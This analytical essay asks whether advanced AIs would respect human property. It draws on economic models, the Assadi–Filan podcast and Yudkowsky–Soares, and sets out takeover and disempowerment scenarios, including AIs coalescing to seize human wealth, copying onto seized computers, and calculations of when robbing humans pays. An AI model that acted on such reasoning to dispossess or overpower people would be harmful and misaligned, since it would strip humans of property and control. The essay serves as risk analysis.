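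People who expect a share of seized property have a reason to welcome the seizure, which is good evidence that it can be confined to one group. *Expropriations of Foreign Property and Political Alliances* (2020) reviews twentieth-century cases in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America and distinguishes three kinds of ally that governments sought when they took foreign property: organised labour, domestic business owners, and parts of the civil service or ruling party. Each expected a reward, including the domestic business owners, who should have been alarmed according to the precedent argument. In the model in *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (2022), an autocrat gives some confiscated land to members of the elite to strengthen their support, and some to the people who farm it to weaken their opposition. The more unequal the initial landholding, the more likely his reform is to increase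 that inequality.

### Whether the line stays where it is

All these arrangements need a division between groups that owners expect to last. In the divide-and-conquer equilibrium, the ruler gains 2 a round by robbing A and paying B, but he would gain the same by robbing B and paying A. B is safe only because everyone expects A to be the victim. If the groups are divided by nationality or religion, that expectation might hold for a long time. A division based on loyalty to the ruler is much less reassuring, since the ruler decides who is loyal. The rulers in Cason and Mui's experiment readily switched victims when a beneficiary gave them trouble.

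A group's strength can also affect whether the government targets it. Camboni and Porcellacchia (2020) argue in *A Theory of Political Favoritism and Internal Conflicts* that a government prevents joint resistance by ranking social groups and taxing the stronger ones less. A favoured group that grows weaker may therefore lose its position even if it has done nothing to offend the government.

A ruler also cannot easily promise that one seizure will be the last. According to an American Economic Association summary of work by the economists Cao and Lagunoff, autocrats would like to make one massive transfer to their favoured elite and then commit to a stable allocation of property, but they cannot bind themselves without an independent judiciary. Everyone outside the elite thus has reason to expect another seizure. This is still a precedent effect, but it may fall mostly on people whose alarm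 the ruler can safely ignore.

The favoured group, B, may accept some seizure of A's property, but it should not want A to lose so much that it can no longer resist. B is protected against a ruler who wants to rob everyone because A would resist alongside it, and B has no other partner. With more groups, this danger arises later. If it takes three groups out of five to stop a ruler, he can ruin two and the other three can still stop him. All three are then needed, so each faces the choice that B faced in Weingast's game.

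## The argument that AIs would spare human property to protect their own

Among advanced AIs, humans will be a group whose help nobody needs, and such groups are often the easiest to rob. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that humans could still be safe. He compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Someone who moves abroad to work looks for people who value his skills, but a retiree mostly needs neighbours who will respect his property, and it matters much less whether they share his values. Hanson thought humans could live comfortably on their savings if the robots used the same law to keep the peace with humans as they used among themselves.

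Many of his readers were more worried that the robots would exterminate everyone. Hanson answered them the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, where he pointed out that the rest of society could agree to get rid of today's retirees and save the cost of supporting them. He gave two reasons why people don't. Organising the attack would be expensive, so it would be worthwhile only against a large enough group. One attack would also make the next easier to organise, so everyone who took part would have more reason to fear becoming a victim later. He had made the same point in a 1994 essay about uploads (computer copies of human minds), where he wrote that if short people killed all the tall people tonight, the blond people might be killed next week.

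This protection depends on how well the group is integrated into the rest of society. Hanson argued that a group with friends and business partners everywhere would hear early about a plan against it and could retaliate or suggest a different victim. Violence is more common between groups that live apart. He therefore advised letting uploads work, lend and trade alongside ordinary people, and warned against treating them as property. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, he recommended making the division between humans and robots less conspicuous than other divisions, and keeping peace between the two groups with the same institutions that each uses internally.

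The comparison with retirees makes human property look safer than it would be in one respect. Most workers expect to retire, and many have retired parents, so they have personal reasons to protect retirees' property. Robots will never become human, so they wouldn't have the same stake in protecting human property.

### Whether the law depends on human feelings

The researcher Katja Grace at first found Hanson's claim unlikely, then partly changed her mind. She described law as a promise by a very large group to side with the victim in any smaller conflict. The promise works as long as most of the power stays with that group. She asked whether the forces that keep power there would work on any agent, or only on agents with human feelings.

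Two of the forces she identified do not seem specific to humans. First, people who want to loot a minority have to recruit a majority without alerting anyone who would punish them, and the more people they approach, the more likely it is that somebody will report them. Second, there is the precedent effect, in which many people who could join the first majority should expect a significant chance of being in the next minority.

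AIs may differ from humans in empathy and conformity. Grace suspected that most people would refuse to rob a powerless minority even if they could do it safely, so the safety of elderly or left-handed people is poor evidence that law protects them. A better test is how societies treat people whom the majority would not mind robbing, such as criminals, certain foreigners and hated minorities. Her impression was that these groups often suffer badly but usually do much better than they would without law, though this was a guess because she had not looked into it extensively.

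Grace also argued that a wide gap in power between robots and humans would not be dangerous in itself. If three agents had as much power as everyone else combined, they could organise a takeover far more easily than millions could. But a large number of powerful robots would find it about as hard to conspire as a large number of humans do, however weak the humans around them were.

Grace was more worried about a clean dividing line between robots and humans. If all the robots expect other robots to take their side, nobody has to recruit conspirators in secret. And if society has no other line as obvious, the robots may see the looting of humans as a special case and a natural place to stop, so they would have little reason to fear further looting. Grace concluded that humans would be safer among a great variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, which would blur the line.

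### From Alaska to AIs

Guive Assadi has given the most detailed recent version of the argument. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to leading AI labs, so he has a professional stake in the development of advanced AI. But his proposal that AIs should own property and be free to refuse work could make them less profitable to build.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property is worth roughly $1 trillion, excluding what the federal government owns. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to remove Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a civil war. He thinks concern for Alaskans is part of the reason they don't seize this property, but the biggest reason is the economic catastrophe that would follow once nobody trusted property rights.

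The arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose other Americans own $150 trillion, discount future income at 4% and face a 0.1% annual risk of seizure. Taking everything in Alaska would make them about 0.7% richer. If the risk then rose to just 0.13%, their property would lose slightly more value than they had gained. But the example doesn't show that the risk would rise, and the cost of fighting a war might deter the 49 states anyway. Assadi's evidence for the catastrophe is the Bolsheviks' policy of War Communism, under which he says industrial output fell by 80%. The Bolsheviks were taking property from almost everyone, so their example is weak evidence about a seizure aimed at one group.

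Assadi expects AIs to reason about humans as Americans do about Alaskans. He describes secure property as a focal point that doesn't depend on affection, shared values, the balance of force or even trade between the parties. He also thinks it doesn't depend on instinct, which in effect answers Grace's question. Many hunter-gatherer groups oblige a successful hunter to share his kill, and they ridicule, ostracise or occasionally murder those who refuse. If large societies protect property because it helps people coordinate, AIs without human instincts could protect it for the same reason. This is a good reason to think AIs would want some system of property, but a weaker reason to think they would want one that includes humans.

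In the future Assadi describes, humans live entirely off their property. They may own land, data companies or chip makers, but not the AIs themselves, and no AI needs to hire them. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (February 2026), he said AIs would still hesitate to rob them because doing so might disrupt the capital markets that AIs use. This argument requires AIs to own property, since an AI without any would lose nothing if property became less safe. Assadi also argues that denying AIs rights would give them a shared reason to revolt and make "AIs against humans" the obvious way to divide into sides.

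### Why a useful AI might protect useless humans

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could take property only from those who produce nothing, so those who work would have no reason to worry. An American can easily imagine being in an Alaskan's position, but an AI that does valuable work is not in the position of a human who does none.

Assadi replied that AIs will one day retire too. He imagined three kinds of AI, from A, the weakest, to C, the strongest. The A AIs do useful work until better systems replace them, and then they live on their savings as humans do. He argued that a rule that the unproductive may lose everything is therefore dangerous for "anyone who's planning to retire at some point". This fills a gap in Hanson's comparison, because an AI that will never become human may still become obsolete.

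The strength of this fear depends on how soon the AI expects to become obsolete. Suppose that it has T useful years left, and that robbing humans would add q to the chance that others will strip it of everything when those years are over. If its property pays a steady income for ever, and it discounts future income at a rate r, then the income it would receive after T years makes up a fraction e^(−rT) of the property's value today. The precedent therefore costs it a fraction of its wealth equal to

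q·e^(−rT)

With r at 4% and T at ten years, the AI loses 67% of its wealth if q is 100%, and 6.7% if q is 10%. If it expects to be useful for fifty years, the losses are 14% and 1.4%. It should join the robbery only if its share of the proceeds exceeds the loss. Rapid AI progress helps humans here because it brings each generation's retirement closer, which makes the loss larger. But an AI that plans to spend its savings while it is still useful has much less to lose.

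The fear would disappear if AIs never became obsolete. Filan thought it plausible that progress would continue after AIs had overtaken humans, but noted that it might eventually reach physical limits. Assadi answered that changing tastes and ways of doing business could still make an old type of AI redundant. Filan also suggested that designers could make AIs easy to upgrade, so that they kept up with each new generation. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too, and Filan answered that nobody designed the human brain for upgrades. If he is right, AIs could escape obsolescence while humans could not, and this part of the argument would fail.

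Assadi also wondered whether AIs might want to retire and enjoy their wealth, which would lead to the same conclusion. He did not want to rest the argument on this, and developers have an obvious reason to prefer AIs that want to keep working.

### When the strongest AIs are safe

Some AIs might be so powerful that nobody could ever rob them. Assadi argued that they would still have a reason to spare human property if they employed or traded with weaker AIs who could be robbed. If the stronger AIs seized human property, the weaker ones might strike or refuse to work for the same wages.

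In Filan's numerical example of this case, the strongest AIs do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40% and humans do none. If the weaker AIs together earn 40 a year and demand 5% more once their savings look less safe, the strongest AIs must pay an extra 2 a year. They then gain from robbing the humans only if the stolen property earns them more than that. The cost would be smaller if the weaker AIs grew less worried and their wages fell again.

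A strike requires the weaker AIs to act together, and each would be tempted to return to work while the others held out, as group B was tempted to stand aside in Weingast's game. Wages could rise without any agreement, because each AI can decide for itself that work pays less if it might lose what it earns. But an AI might instead work harder to replace the security it has lost.

Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs might be able to destroy weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers, whereas Americans from the other 49 states who conquered Alaska could not turn Alaskans into copies of themselves. Assadi replied that computers are easier to wreck than land, so AIs who expected an attack could destroy their own data centre and leave nothing to steal. They agreed that it was an open question how easily AIs could do this.

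Assadi also expected small, cheap AIs to remain the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs, in which case the strongest AIs would have to replace any they destroyed. But the replacements could do the same work without inheriting their predecessors' property, so this protects the jobs more than the workers' savings. The replacements too might ask for higher wages, however, if they knew what had happened.

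### Protection through trade with humans

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and Goldstein also argue that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for harm, but they base their case on continuing trade with humans. Salib, a law professor, said in episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025) that the current system, in which AIs are the property of their makers or owners, probably makes a catastrophe more likely.

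In their model, humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing, while each gets 1,000 if both attack. Without trade, attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does. Contracts let the two sides repeat a small exchange, worth 3 to each, for as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001, more than a successful attack would have gained it. Even with trade, a side that expects an attack does best to attack as well.

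Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally mean only that more exchanges were needed. But their result fails if the discounting is heavy enough. If δ is again the value today of 1 in the next round, an endless series of exchanges is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. An AI that discounted by 1% a round would value all future trade at 300, so it would attack. The payoffs are only illustrative, and larger gains from trade would lower the threshold, but an impatient AI may have reason to attack no matter how long trade could continue.

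Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could, even after AIs become better than humans at every task. An AI short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, because it has better uses for the chips and humans don't need them to live. If energy is the scarce resource, humans compete for it by staying alive, and the AI would have an incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein accept that their form of protection fails once human labour has no value to AIs.

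Assadi's argument is meant for that situation. The restraint comes from AIs' dealings with one another, so it could hold even if humans were worthless as trading partners. Salib and Goldstein's model has only two players, humans and AIs, so it has no bystanders who could be alarmed by an attack. Both kinds of protection could also matter at different times, with trade protecting humans at first and precedent protecting them once they have nothing left to sell.

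In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) relies more on ordinary law enforcement. He imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it steals or uses violence, it risks imprisonment or deactivation, which would stop it from making paperclips. It would do better to earn money and buy them. A commenter replied that human society depends on nearly everyone wanting to fit in, a trait that powerful AIs may not share. This is Grace's question again, and Barnett's answer holds only while somebody can punish the AI. Once AIs control most of the available force, humans need some AIs to punish others on their behalf, and Barnett's example does not explain why they would.

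### What kind of future the argument needs

The argument fails if a single AI becomes able to do everything by itself. Such an AI would need no investors or workers, and nobody else would be left to draw lessons from what it does. Assadi thinks this would most likely happen through a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly improve their own software. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, this depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if that number is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below. Assadi thought there was about an even chance that the number had recently been above 1. But he expected it to be lower when AIs had to manage with a fixed stock of chips and generate all their own data, and he put the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10%. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds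 It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are less confident than Assadi that there will be many rival AIs, and consider a single dominant AI plausible.

A group of AIs that coordinated perfectly would be just as dangerous, because it would not need property rights to settle its members' disputes. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than humans but not perfectly. He also argues that a large difference in skill need not lead to robbery when both sides belong to the same legal system. Amazon is far better at organising people than a man selling ice cream on the beach, yet it does not rob him. But Amazon is subject to a government that neither of them controls, whereas in a world run by AIs, those enforcing the law would also be AIs.

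Assadi therefore wants AIs to enter the existing property system gradually, while they still need human partners. He thinks this will happen because their abilities are uneven. In January 2026 he noted that leading models beat most programmers at competitive programming but still struggled to book a flight. He expected them to overcome such weaknesses gradually. By the time human labour was worthless, AIs would have built up savings and contracts under rules that also protected humans. A society of powerful AIs that developed separately and then suddenly encountered humans would have no such ties.

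Having many AIs also creates a danger. Filan suggested that each AI might have a small chance, say 0.5%, of seizing some human property, and that once one had done so, others would have less reason to hold back. If 100 AIs each had that chance independently, the chance of at least one seizure would be 39%. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning", but thought that AIs might police one another to protect the system. Salib and Goldstein see a related problem in how easily AIs can copy themselves. They would deny AIs a right to reproduce without oversight, because an AI that could coordinate with many copies of itself might no longer have a reason to cooperate with humans.

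Even if everything goes well, humans will probably own a much smaller share of the world's wealth. Assadi expects AIs to earn more than humans, invest the money and eventually control most property. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses the term "peaceful human disempowerment" for a future in which humans lose much of their relative wealth and influence, but without violence and without losing all their rights. The precedent argument gives AIs a reason not to take what humans own, but no reason to stop growing richer relative to humans.

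Assadi told AXRP that the chance of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery was in the range of 5 to 10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they didn't. He named the sudden rise of a single AI as a large part of the remaining risk. These figures are rough and exclude lesser losses. He expects wars and revolutions to continue, and some people to lose their property in them. By his estimates, property rights would remove only about 5 to 10 percentage points of risk, and humans would have an 80 to 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe even if AIs had no property to protect. Most of his optimism must therefore come from other beliefs, such as his view that efforts to give AIs good values are basically working.

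## The argument that AIs could take human property and stay secure themselves

Assadi's argument depends on AIs seeing the robbery of humans as a threat to themselves, but Yudkowsky and Soares think they would not. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody who watches a man take eggs from a hen in his barn concludes that he is a thief, and his neighbours still trust him with their money. In the same way, they say, AIs could violate human property rights and respect each other's without contradiction.

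Yudkowsky and Soares also think it would be odd for AIs to keep respecting human property. Two AIs could agree on what each of them owns without needing to add that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who could not put up much of a fight. They call an agreement that did include this a "joint hallucination", in which AIs imagine that slow and stupid primates control almost everything.

Their other analogy is a city whose laws put ordinary mice in charge. The mice might make decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. They own most of the property, and the human residents must use it for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with almost all the power. They don't claim to know when this would happen or what government would follow, but they say the starting point is too far from equilibrium to last.

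The hen analogy assumes that observers learn how someone will treat them only from how he treats beings they consider like themselves. This goes further than the earlier example of insiders who trust a government that robs outsiders. Those insiders had to believe that the government might be especially loyal to them. The farmer's neighbours don't need to believe this of him, because they don't regard taking eggs as a breach at all.

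However, the farmer keeps his good name partly because every farmer collects eggs. Suppose AIs think there is a 90% chance that a particular AI is a trustworthy partner, and it then seizes a human's land. If every AI would do the same, trustworthy or not, the others learn nothing and their estimate stays at 90%. If only 5% of trustworthy AIs would do it, compared with 50% of untrustworthy ones, their estimate falls to 47%. In the future Assadi describes, AIs would have respected human property for decades, so the first to seize some would be acting unusually, and the others would have reason to trust it less. The risk of losing trust protects humans much less against a seizure that all the AIs join at once.

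The mouse city also differs from Assadi's future. A mouse can't sign a lease or notice that it has been cheated, and the human residents have to obey the mice as well as respect their property. Assadi's humans understand what they own and don't need to govern anyone. AIs would also have bought much of their own property from humans, so they might be wary of declaring human titles void.

But the mice could lose everything without a robbery. The residents could manage the property for them, charge high fees and interpret the mice's decisions as they pleased. In August 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, posted *The Problem*, an essay on the risk of extinction, to the forum LessWrong. A commenter on the essay predicted something similar for humans, with AIs dispossessing most people by accepted means such as manipulative advertising, small print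 and lobbying to rewrite the law. The precedent argument hardly applies here, since an owner who loses his savings through a bad contract has not suffered a seizure that would alarm other owners. Weaker AIs might want rules against these methods, but they could ask for rules that protect only AIs.

### Drawing the line around the owners

A commenter called Roko argued in the same thread that property rights had survived thousands of years of change and would probably survive AI too. Another commenter accepted that nearly everyone loses when theft is normal, because people then spend more on protection than the average thief gains, but argued that a group of owners can avoid this loss by allowing theft only from outsiders. The commenter called this "gerrymandering" property rules, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, and gave American slavery as an example. The group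 needs enough force and a clear marker that lets its members act together without turning on each other. The commenter thought the difference between AIs and humans would be such a marker.

This argument is stronger than the hen analogy because it explains what AIs would gain from drawing a line between human and AI owners: they could take humans' property while keeping the benefits of secure property among themselves. It also fits the divide-and-conquer equilibrium in Weingast's game, where one group profits from the robbery of the other as long as everyone expects the victim to stay the same.

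The reply in the thread was that coalitions rarely follow the obvious divisions between groups. White Germans fought white Englishmen, though they barely differed, and each side looked for allies among distant foreigners. This is a fair point about wars between rivals of similar strength, but those foreigners had soldiers and supplies to offer. Humans who could add little to an AI coalition would be less attractive allies.

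Assadi gives a similar reply on his blog, guive. He argues that most natural divisions of the world do not lead to war, and that few wars end in extermination. He asks why AIs would unite against humans when they could form mixed coalitions of AIs and humans, or fight among themselves once humans no longer mattered. But AIs could rob humans without uniting worldwide. If they split into hostile blocs, each bloc could rob the humans in its own territory, and only the AIs within that bloc would need to agree.

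Someone in the MIRI thread compared the danger to a conspiracy of lawyers and accountants. These specialists in contracts could in theory write one that gave them everything their clients own. In practice they settle for high fees and some protection from competition, which is far safer and easier to organise. Critics answered that lawyers would be more dangerous if they outnumbered everyone else, thought faster and had military supremacy. One critic added that the risk depends on how natural it is to gang up on a particular group and how well the victims can organise, and thought humans would do badly on both counts. Even if the comparison holds, it suggests only that humans would avoid losing everything at once, since lawyers still take some of their clients' wealth in fees.

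The line between humans and AIs may not stay clear. Filan said he would count a digital emulation of a human as human, although it would run on a computer as an AI does, and heavily upgraded humans would be another doubtful case. Assadi draws a warning from Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. Niemöller became a dissident when the regime turned on Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his congregation. Assadi says the line had moved, but Niemöller had felt secure until then.

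### How likely the line would have to be to move

An AI does not need to be sure that the line will move before it has a selfish reason to leave humans alone. Suppose that humans own a share s of all wealth and that the AIs would divide it among themselves in proportion to what they already have. As before, q is the chance that the robbery will later cause an AI to lose everything when it becomes obsolete in T years, and r is the interest rate. Robbing humans multiplies the AI's wealth by 1/(1 − s), but the added danger then reduces its value by a fraction q·e^(−rT). Restraint leaves the AI richer if

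q·e^(−rT) > s

The table shows how large q must be at an interest rate of 4%.

| Share of wealth that humans own | AI expects to be obsolete in 10 years | AI expects to be obsolete in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 7.4% |
| 5% | 7.5% | 37% |
| 10% | 15% | 74% |
| 50% | 75% | No chance is high enough |
| 90% | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

Yudkowsky and Soares's "joint hallucination" belongs in the bottom row, because they imagine humans owning nearly everything. Fear of obsolescence could not protect humans there, however uncertain the line was. Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually. That would move humans towards the top of the table, where even a slightly uncertain line gives AIs a reason for restraint. Humans would therefore be in most danger if they still owned most of the world's wealth when AIs stopped needing them.

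The calculation leaves out any fall in production, which would strengthen the case for restraint. It also assumes that AIs act on their long-term interests as a group, but a single AI that could rob many humans by itself would keep far more than a proportional share.

### Taking only from those who produce nothing

In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan suggested that AIs could rob only owners who do no useful work, and Assadi replied that AIs would fear becoming obsolete themselves. That fear gives them a reason to oppose a rule that covers everyone who is unproductive, but AIs could adopt a rule that covers only unproductive humans. An AI that watched others rob humans would still have some reason to worry, because the victims would fit both rules and it could not tell which one the robbers were following. The robbers could try to reassure it by promising obsolete AIs a secure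 income, but they might later gain by breaking that promise too.

The same question came up in the MIRI thread about pensioners and people with disabilities. One reason to protect them is that people expect to grow old themselves. A commenter called CronoDAS mentioned another, which is that people who can't work often have working relatives who care about them. When the Nazis killed people with severe mental illness, their families objected. This kind of protection doesn't require any AI to fear for itself, but it helps humans only if productive AIs care about particular humans as relatives do.

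### Copies on seized computers

Filan pointed out that AIs could run copies of themselves on seized computers, which suggests that they would have more to gain from conquest than humans do. Assadi replied that the victims could wreck the computers, and that human conquerors can also raise more children on the land they take. He thought owners now put less effort into guarding each computer than they did when one filled a locked room. Filan expected that to change if computers became valuable enough.

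The ability to make copies gives AIs a strong reason to want computers, but it does not in itself make theft better than trade. Suppose a computer earns its owner 40 a year and would earn 60 if it ran copies of a better AI. That AI could rent the computer for 50 and keep 10, and both sides would gain. If the AI stole the computer instead, it would keep all 60, but the extra 50 is only the rent it avoided paying. It would save just as much by stealing land that rents for 50.

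More seriously, copying could reduce AIs' fear of each other. Copies that share one goal may not mind which of them holds the property. If copies of a few models owned most of the world's wealth, they would have little reason to expect that they would later rob each other. One commenter in the MIRI thread thought scheming by AIs with shared aims would be a far worse problem than scheming among humans.

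In Assadi's reply about sabotage, attackers would hold back because they expected to find a wrecked data centre, not because they feared a precedent. But the threat of sabotage mainly protects the AIs who live there and can destroy it. Humans who merely own the building may be unable to carry out the threat, and the AIs inside have no reason to do it for them if the new owner will let them stay.

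### What humans do to animals

Humans are the most obvious example of a group that takes from others while keeping property safe among its own members. Yudkowsky and Soares note that nobody respected the property rights of dodos, and that the few laws protecting animals reflect human values and tastes. A commenter in the MIRI thread saw no reason for superintelligent AIs to give humans more property rights than humans give rats.

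Assadi argues that humans don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. He borrows an example from Katja Grace, who suggested that ants could do valuable jobs such as cleaning pipes if people could explain the work and offer payment. AIs will be able to talk to humans, so he thinks this obstacle won't exist between them. Filan wondered whether AIs might develop forms of cooperation that humans couldn't understand, just as an ant can't understand a joint-stock company. Assadi answered that people still take part in the kinds of trade they understand, as an ice cream seller does alongside Amazon.

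Filan objected that many animals seem to understand that they don't want to be killed, and humans kill them anyway. Assadi replied that animals don't refrain from killing in return. They kill each other, and even cattle sometimes kill people. Filan pointed out that the precedent argument did not require such reciprocity. In that argument, AIs spare humans because they fear what more advanced AIs might do to them. By the same reasoning, humans should spare pigs for fear of what AIs will learn from the example, but humans kill pigs anyway.

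Assadi replied on AXRP that most people have never considered the possibility, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. Filan's impression was that even among people who work on AI risk, vegetarians are a minority, though more common than elsewhere.

The people in Filan's example know the precedent argument better than almost anyone, yet most of them have not changed what they eat. This is some evidence that fear of a distant precedent is a weak motive. The comparison is loose, though, because one person's diet will hardly affect how future AIs behave, whereas if an AI robbed humans, other AIs would see it and could soon do the same to that AI.

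Reciprocity may still matter because it affects who counts as a member of the group. AIs could group together all beings that can make and keep agreements, which would include humans and exclude pigs. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that AIs could instead include only those who can prove their good faith, perhaps by letting others inspect their minds. Both boundaries are clear, and the comparison with animals gives no reason to expect AIs to choose the one that includes humans.

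Roko's side of the thread drew a different distinction, that animals are property and have never been owners. That explains why the police don't protect a pig from the butcher, but not why humans never let animals own anything. A critic answered that animals can't resist and their labour is worth little, so humans would have no reason except kindness to include them among owners. Humans may one day be in the same position relative to AIs. But they would start as owners, so AIs would have to take away rights that everyone had recognised, and other AIs would be more likely to notice that than a failure to grant rights in the first place.

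Filan also considered what would happen if AIs kept discovering new forms of cooperation. Any AI that might miss the next advance would have a reason to protect those who had missed the last one. He thought it unlikely that exactly one advance remained, but the advances would presumably run out eventually. The most capable AIs would then no longer risk missing one, and humans would have to rely on weaker AIs being ready to strike.

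### One breach leading to others

Filan's worry about a chain of seizures arose from a discussion of white settlers taking Cherokee land. He noted that property rights are hard to restore once somebody has broken them. If AIs policed one another, as Assadi suggested, the danger could fall considerably. In the earlier example of 100 AIs, stopping nine attempts in ten would cut the chance of a successful seizure from 39% to about 5%. With a thousand AIs and the same policing, the chance would again be 39%.

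Enforcement also depends on who breaks the rule. Assadi thought the United States should have stopped the settlers, but Filan answered that the country would have struggled to restrain its own president, Andrew Jackson, who sided with them. Weaker AIs would have the same difficulty if the strongest AI broke the rule, or if the offender were in charge of enforcing it.

AIs would have a selfish reason to stop the first theft from humans only if the thefts might spread to their own property. Even then, each AI might leave the work to the others. Suppose a theft would cost each of 100 AIs $1, and stopping it would cost $20. Together they would save $80 by stopping it, but any AI that acted alone would lose $19.

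### Reasons for restraint that do not depend on fear

Retirement, strikes and policing protect human property only if at least some AIs believe that their own property could be taken too. The strongest AIs may feel safe and still avoid provoking a strike, but the weaker ones have to be worried enough to start one.

Human resistance could deter AIs even then. Assadi told AXRP that insurgents often inflict heavy damage on a much stronger opponent before they lose. Filan added that the more valuable AIs' possessions become, the more a human attack could destroy, unless AIs are also much better at guarding them. If humans owned 5% of all wealth and could destroy AI property worth 6% of it while being robbed, the AIs would end up poorer. Assadi didn't base his argument on this, and he was not at all optimistic about a future in which humans carried out terrorist attacks on AIs. A threat of violence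 could also give AIs a reason to disarm humans first.

AIs might also spare humans because they like them. Assadi thinks that Anthropic's AI model Claude already has an affection for humans comparable to people's love of dogs, and he expects AIs to feel something similar, at least at first. Filan doubts that one company's model shows how its competitors' models will behave. Assadi expects AIs' values to drift as later generations replace earlier ones, and he wants property rights in place before that affection fades.

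## How investors and other owners have reacted to seizures

Filan and Assadi disagree about what an AI would conclude from watching others rob humans. People have often seen other people's property seized, and share and bond prices reflect some of what they concluded.

Owners who fear a seizure will accept less for an asset. To detect this, economists often calculate an "abnormal return", the part of a price change that the whole market's movement does not explain. If a share normally moves in step with the market, and it falls 3% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −2%. This shows which owners were more alarmed than others. But it can miss a general precedent effect, because a seizure that frightened all owners equally would lower the whole market, and the calculation subtracts the market's movement.

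### The companies that fell with Yukos

In 2003 the Russian authorities began to arrest managers and shareholders of Yukos, a large private oil company. By the end of 2004 they had sold its main production unit to collect taxes they said it owed. *Is Political Risk Company-Specific?* (Goriaev and Sonin, 2005) measured how Russian shares reacted to news about the affair. Yukos had significant negative abnormal returns even on news of charges against its managers that did not formally concern the company. The result is not explained by a few dramatic events, such as the main arrests.

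Shareholders in other companies reacted too. Among private companies, those that disclosed less about themselves were more sensitive to news about Yukos, especially news of charges against its employees. If a fall in a share's price reflects only fear of seizure, the earlier formula, value = D/(r + h), converts the fall into a rise in the hazard. Suppose investors require 10% a year from Russian shares, and bad news about Yukos lowers an opaque company's shares by 8% and a transparent company's by 1%. The hazard has then risen by about 0.9 percentage points a year at the opaque company and about 0.1 points at the transparent one.

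The reaction also depended on which part of the state had acted. News about regulators mostly affected the whole industry, while news about law-enforcement agencies affected large private companies, especially those privatised in the loans-for-shares auctions of the 1990s, when well-connected bankers obtained major state companies cheaply. Opaque state-owned companies, such as the gas producer Gazprom, were significantly less sensitive.

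Investors seem to have asked whether a prosecutor could do the same to their own company. Someone who had acquired an oil field in a dubious auction had good reason to worry. Gazprom's shareholders had less, because the state was their partner. The government had not said which kinds of owners were at risk, so investors inferred it from the characteristics of the victim.

A more mundane explanation is that shares in secretive companies fall further on any bad news. The Gazprom result counts against this, since shares in secretive state companies should then have fallen too. A stronger objection is that the evidence comes from a single affair in one country, and that share prices reflect alarm but don't measure whether anyone invested less. Still, some owners who had lost nothing clearly responded, and the owners of opaque private companies responded more than others.

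### Foreign firms and their compatriots

Foreign firms have a clearer dividing line for judging whether a seizure threatens them too. In May 2009 a fire at a Russian-owned casino in Dnepropetrovsk, Ukraine, killed nine people, and the government ordered every gambling establishment in the country to close. A day after the official shutdown, almost half of the casinos appeared to be operating again, and the firm whose casino had burned reopened its other branches. The Estonian firm Olympic Entertainment Group, which had 24 casinos and 655 employees in Ukraine, could not legally do the same. It waited 27 days and then liquidated its business there, which it estimated cost it about $28 million.

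Wellhausen (2015) uses the case to introduce the argument of *The Shield of Nationality*. When a government breaks a contract with a firm, other firms from the victim's country tend to treat the breach as a warning and either fight or leave, while firms from other countries appear indifferent. She bases this on statistical analysis and on field research in Ukraine, Moldova and Romania.

A firm's nationality affects how much danger it is in, as well as how alarmed it feels. A firm can sue a foreign government under an investment treaty only if the firm's home country has signed it. A quarrel between two governments can put all the firms from one country at risk, and diplomats mainly help their own nationals. A German firm in Ukraine could rely on German diplomats and a German treaty, and Ukraine's treatment of an Estonian casino company weakened neither. According to Wellhausen, firms in the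 same industry have less reason to support each other, because a firm can gain when its competitor loses.

That differs from the Yukos result, where news about regulators spread through the industry, because a regulator usually works on one industry at a time, while a government that breaks an investment treaty breaks a promise to one country's firms. In both cases, alarm spread among the owners against whom the government could use the same power.

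If only firms of the victim's nationality react to a broken contract, a government loses less by breaking one when its investors come from many countries. Suppose a government hosts foreign investment worth 100 and would gain 3 by breaking one firm's contract. Every firm of the victim's nationality would then cut its investment by a tenth, and the government would lose 0.5 for each unit withdrawn. If all the investors come from one country, the breach costs the government 5, so it keeps the contract. If they come in equal parts from five countries, the breach costs only 1, which is less than the gain. More foreign investment might therefore make each investor less secure if it comes from a wider range of countries. However, Wellhausen finds that governments break contracts with the largest national groups as well as the smallest, so a group's size is not a reliable guide to its safety.

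Her definition of a breach includes anything that foreign investors regard as expropriation, whether or not a court would agree, so some of the indifference may be a reasonable response to a minor dispute over another firm's taxes. Indifference can also be hard to distinguish from an inability to leave. A firm that has already built a factory may stay because it can't move it, and then demand a higher return before building another.

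Between 1990 and 2013, governments in some 110 countries nationalised at least 150 foreign investments, and foreign investors publicly sued them well over 550 times. Yet the stock of foreign direct investment in emerging economies had reached $6.6 trillion by 2010. These figures suggest that one breach does not make every investor leave, though investors might have put in more if governments had treated them better.

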